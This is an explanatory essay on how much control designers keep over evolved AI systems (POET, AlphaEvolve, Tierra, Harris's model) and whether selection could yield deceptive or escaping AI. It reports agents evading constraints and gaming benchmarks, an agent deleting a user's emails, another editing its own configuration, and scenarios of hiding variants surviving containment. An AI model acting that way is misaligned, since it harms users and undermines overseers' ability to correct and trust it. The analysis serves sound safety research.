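# Designer control over evolved AI systems, and whether evolution produces human-like minds

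## How evolutionary search works and what its designer decides

Evolutionary search produces designs by breeding them. A computer holds a population of candidates, which might be programs, antenna shapes or the neural networks that drive robots. It uses a rule to choose which candidates to drop, copies the others with small changes, and repeats the process, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Engineers have used the method for decades on narrow problems. Some AI researchers hope that it, or methods modelled on it, will produce artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI at least as smart as humans. Their precedent is natural evolution, which produced human beings without anyone designing them.

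That hope raises questions about control and resemblance. The people who set up such a search choose its conditions but never write the winning design, so how much of the result do they decide, and does their influence last as the search goes on? And would the resulting minds resemble human minds, which evolution also produced? The answers depend on how these searches run.

### The loop and its settings

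Every evolutionary search needs variation, inheritance and selection. Candidates must differ, copies must resemble their originals, and some candidates must leave more copies than others. Features that help a candidate get copied then become more common, whether the candidates are organisms or computer programs.

Suppose an engineer wants to evolve a controller that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk. She first chooses an encoding, the form in which the computer stores each candidate. Here each controller is a list of a few hundred numbers, the connection strengths of a small neural network, so the search can only find behaviours that such a list can express. She chooses how copies vary. Each copy might have a tenth of its numbers changed slightly at random (mutation), and it might also mix the numbers of two parents. She builds the environment, a flat floor with simulated gravity. She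 writes the fitness function, the measure the search uses to select candidates for copying, and chooses metres travelled in ten seconds. She also decides how many controllers are copied. Here the best 20 out of 100 leave five offspring each, and the offspring replace the whole previous generation. Finally, she decides when to stop, say after 200 generations or when the best score has stopped rising. The gait itself comes from the search, since she doesn't describe one in any of these decisions.

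Now take a variant, some particular arrangement of the numbers, that always puts its owner among the best 20, and ignore mutation for the moment. One copy leaves 5. Those 5 all rank in the top 20, so they leave 25. In the next round 25 copies compete for 20 breeding places, and the 20 that get in leave 100, which is the whole population. The takeover lasts three generations. (Had the engineer let the best 50 leave two offspring each, a variant that always made the top 50 would have needed seven, so the selection rule sets the pace.)

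That arithmetic is the same regardless of why the variant scores well. The variant may produce a decent stride, or it may make the robot stiffen and topple forward, which reliably covers about a metre while its rivals fall backwards. In the second case, the engineer ends up with 100 controllers that topple. Anything else the winning controller does, such as twitching the robot's left leg, spreads along with it. Real searches are messier, because mutation keeps damaging good copies and occasionally improves one. But the designer's wishes still affect the search only through what she measures and which controllers she copies, and much of the argument about control concerns the difference between what she wants and what she measures.

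### One success, and what it proves

The reason to expect general intelligence from such a process is that evolution has already produced it. The computer scientist Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, made this one of the main arguments for a research programme. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) calls Darwinian evolution an existence proof and says that learning as much as possible automatically is "the only approach that we are certain can work".

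The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers made older versions of the argument, which Shulman and Bostrom critique in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They separate two lines of reasoning. The first is that a blind process produced intelligence, so the problem cannot be all that hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that engineers will run evolution itself on computers fast enough to complete the same amount of selection in a human timescale. Both assume that producing human-level intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution, and human existence is weaker evidence for that than it seems.

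Even if evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them. They would find the same thing if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life. Because of this observation selection effect, in which observers necessarily find themselves where intelligence evolved, we can't tell which case is true just from the fact that it evolved here.

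How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. One position, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. It therefore favours easy evolution, though Shulman and Bostrom concede that it does so almost before anyone looks at the evidence. The main alternatives require studying the evolutionary record to see how long the various steps took and which abilities arose more than once. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, though it rules out many particular accounts of where the difficulty lay. One success shows that intelligence can evolve, but it does not give the success rate that anyone planning an evolutionary search would want to know.

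The second line of reasoning also needs a computer, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate how large by counting the neurons that natural selection had to work with. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive, and if each has the $10^5$ neurons of a fruit fly, the total is $10^{24}$. Allowing another factor of ten for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals brings it to $10^{25}$. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 floating-point operations in a very simple model and 1.2 million in an electrophysiologically realistic one. The most detailed models need three or four orders of magnitude more operations than the realistic one, and models that lump neurons together need two or three orders of magnitude fewer than the very simple one. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the required speed by $10^9$. They estimate that the computer would have to perform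 between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second.

The top of the range is the product $10^{25} \times 10^{10} \times 10^9 = 10^{44}$. With the least demanding neuron model on their list, at about one operation per second, the same multiplication gives $10^{34}$, so the printed lower figure seems to be three orders of magnitude too low unless it includes some further reduction. Either figure was far beyond the K computer in Japan, the fastest in the world when they wrote, at $10^{16}$. Computers were then gaining an order of magnitude about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds fifteen orders, just enough to reach the bottom of the range as printed.

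But an engineer would not need to repeat all of evolution. Much of natural selection went into matters an engineer can skip, such as arms races between parasites and immune systems, and it kept producing mutations that are always lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they say that 5, 10 or 25 would all be compatible with what they know. Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could be modest if abstract test worlds suffice and prohibitive if the worlds must be physically exact. Given this uncertainty, the estimate is evidence against repeating evolution by brute force, but it gives very little information about a cleverer search, whose feasibility depends on how much computation it saves.

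### Searching with a target and without one

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a better fitness function could make evolutionary search more efficient. Natural selection never favoured intelligence as such, and often worked against it, because big brains use energy and take a long time to mature. An engineer could select for intelligence deliberately, using a series of tests that gradually get harder. This would be a directed search, which optimises a stated measure of the desired outcome, like the search for a walking robot.

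Clune thinks that directed search is usually the wrong tool for a goal this remote. He borrows an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by keeping those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so the search has no basis for selecting among them. A misleading score is worse than one that is always zero, because it can keep rising while the population heads into a dead end. The same problem occurs in technology, where rewarding engineers for devices that heat food ever faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

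Clune's alternative is open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and more complex things with no fixed target. (Novelty search, which ignores the objective and rewards only new behaviour, is a related but more extreme method.) The model is life on Earth, where each new organism adds problems that others can survive by solving. Gazelles create an opportunity for cheetahs, and cheetahs create one for the microbes that live inside them. Evolution produced human intelligence along the way. Open-ended search does not require anyone to define or measure intelligence beforehand, and Clune expects that we will recognise it when we see it.

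The two positions are closer than they first appear. Clune accepts that a target works when the learner is already near it. A smooth series of tests would avoid the problem with the bacteria if someone could write it down, but Clune doubts that anyone can, because the useful intermediate steps tend to look irrelevant until afterwards.

His own plan is to build what he calls AI-generating algorithms, which start simple and learn for themselves how to produce general AI. He contrasts this with the usual "manual" path, on which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then have to fit them together. His list of candidate building blocks runs to dozens and is far from complete. He argues that learned solutions have historically overtaken hand-designed ones. For example, computer vision programs once relied on hand-designed detectors for edges and textures, but from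 about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook them.

The plan has three parts, or "pillars":

- An outer algorithm searches for the architecture, the layout of the network, instead of leaving that to human designers.
- The outer algorithm also searches for the learning procedure. It might adjust a network over many tasks until the network's own activity amounts to a good way of learning a new one, much as evolution shaped brains that then learn within a lifetime.
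- The system generates its own training environments, in an order that suits what its agents can already do. Clune considers this the hardest part and the least studied.

An early attempt at the third part, by Clune and his colleagues, is the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET. It starts with an easy obstacle course and a controller for a simulated walking robot. Once the controller does well enough, POET copies the course and makes a slight change, such as wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground. It discards the new course if it is too hard for every controller in the population or too easy for any of them. Otherwise, it copies the controller that does best on the new course and starts improving the copy there. POET also transfers controllers between existing courses, and in many cases the transferred controller gets much further than one that had been stuck on that course.

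POET has no target in the sense that there is no final course the robots must eventually cross. Its designers still made nearly every other decision on the engineer's list. They chose an encoding for the courses that allows only hills, gaps and stumps, so POET can't produce other obstacles, such as doors. They wrote the rule that excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. They scored the robots conventionally, for crossing each course as fast as possible. At least in a system this small, the designers of an open-ended search still control the starting conditions and the local rules.

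Clune objects to people calling his plan an "evolutionary approach", partly because the label puts off machine-learning researchers and partly because the outer algorithm could use gradients, the step-by-step corrections that train ordinary neural networks, instead of evolution. An AI-generating algorithm also does not have to be open-ended. Its designer could make passing the Turing test the goal and have the algorithm stop when it succeeds.

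### Three ways to be human-like

Clune's essay also touches on the three senses in which an artificial mind might resemble ours, which are easy to confuse. A system can be human-like in its abilities, able to do what people can do. Clune's working definition of general AI, as smart as humans or smarter, concerns only abilities. A system can also be human-like in its inner workings, reaching its results by processes similar to those in a human brain. Clune describes a "mimic path" to AI whose followers want this and try to rebuild the brain in detail. Finally, a system can be human-like in its motives. Clune worries that a researcher who recreated nature's violent competition to speed up the search might get an AI with human vices, including hatred, jealousy and deception.

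A system can be human-like in one of these senses but not in another. A pocket calculator matches a human ability without using a human process, and a machine could in principle be as jealous as a person while running on machinery very unlike a brain. If we have evidence that a system is human-like in one sense, we therefore need a further argument to conclude that it is human-like in another.

### AlphaEvolve

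Today's evolutionary searches are far more modest than Clune's plan. The best documented is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. It evolves computer programs, using a large language model to write the variations.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves programs in a repeating cycle. The system draws a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs for inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for an improvement. It then applies the model's edits to the code, tests the new program automatically, and stores promising results in the database with their scores. In a diagram in the paper, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?".

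The user makes much the same decisions as the robot engineer. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a test, which must return one or more numbers. The user also marks which blocks of code the system may rewrite, and the rest stays unchanged. The user can add background reading, choose the language models, and arrange the tests in order of difficulty so that weak candidates fail early, using little computation. If a quality such as simplicity is hard to compute, a language model can grade it to provide another score.

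Newer systems differ from older ones mainly in how they produce variation. The walking robots changed through small random adjustments, while AlphaEvolve's edits come from a language model that was trained on a great deal of human code and can see what has worked so far. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source system of the same type, describes language models in this role as "mutation operators". Their informed guesses seem to greatly reduce the number of trials needed. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, used millions of samples from small models to evolve single functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, while Novikov and colleagues report that thousands suffice for AlphaEvolve to evolve files of up to hundreds of lines. Using a language model also makes it harder to tell whether evolution itself produces human-like results, because if an evolved program looks like something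 a human would write, the resemblance may come entirely from the model's training.

AlphaEvolve can keep a weaker program of an unusual kind long enough for it to be useful, rather than keeping only the top 20. Its database borrows from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate in each of many categories, and from "island" schemes, in which separate populations breed mostly apart. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to cryptography, gives program length and code complexity as examples of properties that help keep the population diverse.

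The best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve produced a search program that found a method needing only 48 for complex numbers. (Methods with fewer multiplications exist, but they can't be applied repeatedly to larger grids, where the savings matter.) The team scored each program on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The test also rounded every entry of a proposed solution to the nearest whole or half number, so that a close approximation could not count as an exact answer. Across 15 mutations, the system added techniques that were not in the starting program, including random noise in the gradients and a penalty that comes and goes in cycles. The team defined success with some care but had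 little say in how the winning program achieved it.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports using AlphaEvolve mainly in a "search mode", in which it evolves programs that search for a mathematical object instead of evolving the object directly. AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score the candidates, which its developers say rules out tasks that need manual experiments.

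Practical use has spread since. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the first year, reports that the system cut variant detection errors in DNA sequencing by 30% and raised the share of power-grid problems for which a trained model finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Beyer's *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026) reports that the product became available in July to all Google Cloud customers, who provide a baseline algorithm and their goals. Both are a vendor's accounts of its own product. The mathematical results are better supported, since the team published them and anyone can check a multiplication scheme by multiplying it out.

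AlphaEvolve is directed search throughout. It has sped up the training of the language model it runs on, a small instance of AI improving AI, but people chose that task and wrote the test for it.

### Who is after general intelligence this way

A few companies want to go further. Recursive, which Clune co-founded and which came out of stealth in May 2026, is the closest to his plan. In his undated essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing. In its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company predicts that the fastest path to superintelligence will be AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* traces the idea to biological evolution, in which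 organisms adapt to their surroundings and others adapt to them in turn.

Investors have valued Recursive at $4.65 billion, and in July it signed a $410 million computing agreement with Amazon's cloud business. According to the press release, Amazon (2026), Recursive's automated research system has set records on three benchmarks and beaten a two-year-old human leaderboard record. These results are impressive if they hold up, but so far Recursive has publicly shown success only on fixed, stated measures, and the open-ended part of its work remains an ambition.

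Sakana AI, in Tokyo, has founded a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. It describes its past work as a series of evolutionary loops, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a family of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The company builds on existing foundation models, large networks already trained on broad data, rather than trying to repeat evolution from the first replicators. It promotes its approach as efficient, and says that its program-breeding system ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 samples on hard optimisation problems. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* is unusually open about failures for a recruiting document. Over two years, the company's staff have watched evolutionary loops drift away from familiar territory, self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in use, and agents find shortcuts around their constraints. The company calls these failures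 the central engineering problem of the field.

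## The view that control fades as evolution becomes open-ended

Sakana AI treats drift and shortcuts as engineering problems, which suggests that better engineering could solve them. Some AI researchers and evolutionary biologists think the problem is more fundamental. In their view, a designer has the most influence in a directed search like AlphaEvolve and loses it as the search becomes more open-ended, because the evolving systems, rather than the designer, increasingly create the pressures that shape each new generation.

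### From the designer's aim to the agent's own

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) is an early statement of this view by people who want open-ended search to succeed. Clune, whose plan for AI-generating algorithms depends on such search, wrote it with two colleagues from Uber AI Labs. The paper distinguishes three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, which normally includes that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentive is the selection pressure the designer builds into the search. If the search produces agents that can learn, they also have their own incentives, which are whatever they in effect pursue.

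In directed search, the explicit incentive is usually close to the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy. The engineer with the walking robot rewarded metres travelled, which matched her goal slightly less well because a robot can also score by toppling forward. But the measure was still related to movement, and she could watch the winners fall over and add a penalty for falling.

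In open-ended search, the explicit incentive may have no visible connection to the goal. Suppose a designer wants general intelligence and imitates nature by letting digital organisms survive and reproduce as best they can. That rule doesn't directly reward intelligence, let alone friendly intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues call such an incentive a "speculative hypothesis" about which creative forces will lead to the desired result. If the organisms turn out stupid or vicious, the designer has no obvious penalty to add, because the fault may have come from organisms reacting to one another over thousands of generations.

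The explicit incentive also shapes the agent's own incentives only indirectly. Selection acts on what agents do, so it keeps any inner drive that produces successful behaviour under the conditions of the search. Human appetites are the usual example. If the conditions change, the drive can remain after the behaviour has stopped being useful. This can happen in a directed search too, but an open-ended search might produce new kinds of network and new ways of learning, which would make the agent's drives harder to identify. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that neuroscientists haven't yet reverse-engineered the human brain, and existing tools for interpreting neural networks often need much manual work and suit only particular designs.

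They conclude that the designer of an open-ended search is more like the regulator of an economy than the designer of a product. A regulator can change taxes and the rules of competition, with large effects, but she doesn't decide which companies will exist in thirty years or what they will sell. In this comparison, the designer has some control but may find it hard to predict the results of using it. Ecoffet and colleagues give ecological examples. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. But people also bred friendly dogs from wolves, and the paper leaves open whether creativity can be reconciled with control.

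### Why a designer might want agents to outgrow their incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues don't assume that every loss of control is bad. They imagine that natural evolution had the ideal objective of producing beneficial general intelligence, but that its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Humans' ability to reason served that incentive at first, but they then used their reasoning to question their own desires and to pursue things like justice and learning. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from outgrowing the incentive. A society that cared only about maximising reproduction would eliminate most of it as inefficient.

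Much AI safety research starts from the opposite concern, that an agent will pursue its given goal too rigidly. In the standard thought experiment, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips converts the whole planet's resources into them, even though it could understand that the goal is trivial. This relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of ability could have almost any goal. If that is right, the designer should specify the goal very carefully and make sure the agent sticks to it. Ecoffet and colleagues respond that in open-ended search the explicit incentive is only an indirect stand-in for what the designer wants, so an agent that stuck to it forever might be the worse outcome.

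The orthogonality thesis is also a problem for their more hopeful suggestion. An agent that abandons its original incentive could adopt a better goal or a worse one, and the only example of this going well is one that humans have judged in their own favour. Even if the new goal were better, the designer would not have chosen it. So their argument gives a reason to care less about control in some cases, but it doesn't provide a way to keep it.

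### Tierra

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, shows how a search can produce behaviour that its designer never specified. It was a simulated computer whose memory was full of short programs that copied themselves. Ray wrote the first one by hand, using 80 instructions. It located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, requested a free block of memory of that size and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then ran as a separate program.

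Ray also set the rules of this world. The programs took turns running on a simulated processor, and random errors sometimes changed an instruction. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest, though programs that made errors went sooner. A program could write only in its own blocks of memory, but it could read and run the code in any other program's block. Tierra had no score for good behaviour. A type of program became common if it made copies faster than the reaper deleted them.

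Parasites arose in Tierra because programs located code by pattern instead of by fixed address. When a program needed its copying routine, it gave a short pattern, and the processor searched the surrounding memory for the nearest match. A mutation could make a program miscalculate where it ended, so that it copied only its first part and left out the copying routine. The shortened copy could not reproduce alone, but in crowded memory the processor could find a matching routine in a neighbour and run it there, and the routine would copy the program that had called it. One parasite in Ray's system had only 45 instructions, little more than half as many as the ancestor, so it could reproduce faster if both got equal turns.

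The parasites needed hosts, so they did badly wherever they crowded the hosts out. They also gave an advantage to any program that could resist them. Some hosts became immune, and others became hyperparasites, which exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of what to copy with the hyperparasite's own location and length. From then on, the parasite's share of processor time went into producing hyperparasites.

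Ray did not write any of these strategies, but his rules made them possible. If he had prevented programs from running each other's code, this kind of parasite could not have evolved. He had complete control over the conditions and could have switched Tierra off at any moment. But like the regulator, though on a much smaller scale, he had no way to know what the conditions would favour. What they favoured also changed during the run, because the parasites created the pressure to resist them.

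Tierra is weaker evidence about danger because its tiny programs ran inside a simulated machine, and it didn't test whether they could escape. The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that systems like this are open only in the sense that humans don't impose the selection pressures directly, since the programs stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Tierra does show that selection for copying alone can produce exploitation without any intelligence or wish to exploit.

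### Guidance that stops working

If selection pressures keep changing, a safeguard that worked on the early population may fail on a later one. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a version of this argument about open-ended AI agents, mainly those built on large language models. They want safety research to come before deployment, partly because guidance that was appropriate early on may stop working as the agents and their environment change, so someone has to keep updating it.

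Suppose the designers of an obstacle course use a low wall to keep simulated robots away from a dangerous area. The wall works until some robots learn to jump. The designers can build a higher wall, but first they have to notice the jumping, and the higher wall may give an advantage to robots that climb.

Sheth and colleagues also try to show formally why a system that seems safe now might not stay safe. They take their definition of open-endedness from earlier work, which requires a system's outputs to be both novel and learnable to an observer. The outputs are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, there are always later outputs that are harder for her to predict. They are learnable if her predictions of future outputs improve as she keeps watching.

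Let $M_t$ be what the observer has learned by time $t$, and let $h(A)$ be the harm that an output $A$ would cause. Her estimate of the risk is the expected harm given what she knows:

$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t].$$

She accepts an output if this estimate is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. The problem arises when the estimate for one future output is within the threshold but the estimate for a later one exceeds it, so that $R_t(A_{t'})\leq\epsilon$ but $R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon$, where $t<t'<t^*$. Approving the first output then gives no assurance about the second.

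The formula describes how a safety certificate can fail but doesn't prove that one will. Open-endedness is defined partly by unpredictability, so a system that stops surprising its observer is no longer open-ended. But surprising outputs can be harmless. Sheth and colleagues write a similar formula for alignment, meaning agreement with human values, and acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that alignment fails.

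Learnability helps the designer because continued study pays off, but she may not learn fast enough. Sheth and colleagues argue that no open-ended system can maximise speed, novelty and safety together, and that improving two of them makes the third worse. They don't derive this trade-off mathematically, but it is plausible where checking takes human time. A designer who wants to keep control may have to slow the search down.

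Their practical examples involve OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. In one reported case, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after the process that compresses its working memory dropped an instruction to ask for confirmation first. In another, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. In both cases guidance failed while the system was running, but no population was under selection, so the examples support the claim about long-running agents better than the claim about evolution.

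### Competition as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that ordinary competition could have much the same effect as a deliberate evolutionary search, even if nobody intended it. AI development already has the variation, inheritance and selection that evolution needs. Companies build systems that differ from one another, and they reuse code, data and methods from earlier systems. Successful systems attract more users and investment, and other developers imitate them.

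Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. For example, two companies might use AI agents to run part of their business, with one requiring a person to approve every important decision and the other letting its agents act immediately. If the second company grows faster, the first has to loosen its rules or lose customers. Militaries can face the same pressure.

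Hendrycks calls the traits that win such contests selfish in the evolutionary sense. A selfish trait helps its carriers spread at the expense of others, like the missing copying routine in Tierra's parasites. He doesn't mean that the agents must have selfish feelings. Biological species seldom make sacrifices for unrelated species, because individuals that do tend to leave fewer descendants. He thinks AI agents could come under the same pressure in their dealings with humans.

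In this argument, each company may have considerable control over its own systems, but nobody controls the competition between companies. An executive who can switch off every agent in her company still can't stop a rival from using riskier ones.

If AI systems vary, pass on traits and spread at different rates, some kind of selection will occur. The argument is weaker on what that selection will favour. Whether it favours deception depends on what buyers, developers and governments reward, and a buyer who catches an assistant lying may choose a different one. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich have based a reply on this point, comparing AI development to domestication. Hendrycks's argument also depends on competition rewarding selfish behaviour more than people manage to punish it. That seems most likely where deception is hard to detect or where waiting for human approval is expensive.

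### Evolvable AI and the breeder's problem

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the evolutionary argument in an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

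They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce. AlphaEvolve fits this description. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever can spread becomes more common. Tierra is one of their examples, although its environment was artificial.

Real cases can be harder to classify. Anyone can download, modify and copy an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. The original company may have selected for obedience, but a social media platform might select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the three researchers say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry objects that humans are still choosing what they want.

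The three researchers worry even about a breeder scenario. Farmers have bred cows for milk and crops for larger yields, and neither trait helps the organism escape human control. AI developers, however, are likely to breed for cognitive ability. In another passage that Boudry quotes, the researchers say that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control". A system that gets better at planning might also get better at finding its way around restrictions. Selecting for cognitive ability could therefore make control harder if a system wanted to evade restrictions, but this doesn't show that it would want to.

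The breeder also has trouble testing systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that evaluation of complex evolved systems will have to be "phenotypic", meaning based on behaviour without a full understanding of how the systems work. This makes rare failures hard to find. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has only about a 1% chance of revealing it, so the breeder will almost certainly approve the system and copy it.

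### A model with humans controlling only fitness

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes the limits of the breeder's power more precisely. In its model, AI systems write their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, which defines that system's fitness. Humans therefore control selection, while the AIs control variation.

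Harris begins with a standard result from biology. If $\bar f_t$ is the average fitness of the population in generation $t$, the change by the next generation is

$$\bar f_{t+1}-\bar f_t=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(f)}{\bar f_t}+\sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}(f'_n-f_n).$$

The first term is the effect of selection. It can't be negative, because a variance can't be. The second term measures how much more or less fit the offspring are than their parents. In it, $f_n$ is the fitness of parents of type $n$, $f'_n$ is the average fitness of their offspring, and $x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}$ is that type's share of reproduction.

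If half the programs in a population have fitness 1 and half have fitness 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection adds 0.5. If the offspring are exact copies, the new average is 2.5. But if the programs with fitness 3 design successors with fitness 1, the result is different. They produce three quarters of the next generation, so the second term is $0.75\times(1-3)=-1.5$, and the average falls from 2 to 1 even though the humans rewarded the best programs.

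In biology, mutations are usually small and random, and they can be reversed. Harris replaces them with a branching tree of possible programs in which a successor may have little in common with its parent and no lineage returns to an earlier design. Without further assumptions, fitness in this model need not rise and can approach zero. A program's long-term success depends on its lineage exponent, which reflects both the program's own score and how well its line of descendants keeps designing successful programs.

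Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, fitness converges to the highest value that the programs can reach. Selection can therefore remain useful, but his results imply that control over it is enough only under certain conditions, one of which concerns what the AIs do.

High fitness may also be undesirable. Suppose human evaluators give each program points for its real usefulness, but a program can get extra points by deceiving them. An honest program with 10 points for usefulness ties with a deceptive one that has 8 for usefulness and 2 for deception, and both lose to a program with 10 for usefulness and 2 for deception. As long as usefulness and deception can occur together, selection for the total favours both. This is Harris's result for the case where deception adds to fitness.

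Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. That would remove one reward for deceiving human judges, but it would also be a move back towards directed search and could lose some of the creativity that Clune wants. The model leaves out communication between AIs and any ability they have to adapt their designs to human behaviour. It is a first theory of a simplified case, and no data support it yet.

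### When containment selects for escape

Humans control the computing power throughout Harris's model. The ecosystem scenario begins when they lose that control. The three researchers rely here on an analogy with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to reproduce. In the same way, imperfect attempts to contain evolving AI could favour whatever evades them.

Suppose 10,000 self-copying programs are spreading across a network, along with 10 variants that are better at hiding. A security scan deletes 99% of the ordinary programs and half of the variants. That leaves 100 ordinary programs and 5 variants, which then multiply at the same rate. Each scan makes the variants 50 times more common relative to the ordinary programs, so after three scans they make up more than 99% of the population. With a weaker scan, more ordinary programs would survive and the variants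 would take over more slowly.

The calculation assumes that a hiding variant exists and that its copies inherit the ability to hide. Perfect containment would leave no variant to reproduce, and imperfect measures can still delay the spread. Humans eradicated smallpox, though Boudry notes that it is the only human infectious disease they have eradicated.

AI might also adapt faster than bacteria do. A program could save what it has learned in the files that its copies start from, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he developed at work. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this inheritance of acquired traits is one reason AI evolution could outpace biological evolution. Another is that AI could improve itself by design instead of waiting for useful mutations.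 According to the technology site Stuff, the paper suggests that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find and add the code. The nearest thing in biology is horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria acquire genes from one another.

None of this requires human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals. The three researchers therefore regard AGI as "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity" (quoted by Boudry) and think the ability to evolve greater complexity may be the more important milestone. The institute adds that AI and humans depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually take resources that people need to live.

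The rabies example shows that an organism can be dangerous without being intelligent, but not that an AI system of modest ability could survive in the open long enough to evolve. Rabies comes from a lineage that was already good at infecting animals. "Sooner or later" also gives no timescale, and a self-replicating program that people could easily find and delete might not survive that long.

The three researchers recommend central human control over AI reproduction, which the institute says must be "absolute and complete". This follows from their containment argument that partial control selects for evasion. But a regulator would need to know which systems to control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but they want measurable thresholds for when an AI system is evolvable enough to need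 such controls.

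## The view that whoever controls reproduction keeps control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep complete control over AI reproduction because they fear people will lose it. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that this control matters a great deal, but they think people have it today and that it gives them far more say over what evolves than the pessimists think. "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction," Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). If he is right, AI systems could go through many generations of fierce competition without becoming selfish, as long as people choose which ones to copy.

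### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), mainly reply to Hendrycks, who expects market competition to favour selfish AI. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets these conditions. Dog breeding meets them too, so we can infer little from them about what sort of creature will result.

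Boudry and Friederich separate such cases using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in an abstract space with several dimensions. A population is a textbook Darwinian case if it copies accurately but not perfectly, if small changes in design usually cause small changes in success, if specialised cells do the reproducing, and if individuals succeed because of their own features rather than luck. Many populations don't meet all these conditions. Slime moulds have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest, and most computer viruses copy themselves without variation.

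AI development also differs from the textbook case of evolution in other ways. Animals inherit from one or two parents, which gives them a branching family tree, whereas AI developers take ideas from any rival who publishes. Engineers can also replace a whole component at once, while biological lineages usually change in small steps. Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on another difference, which is that intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, and people choose which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think this choice matters more than the foresight, because a breeder can get tame animals even from random variation.

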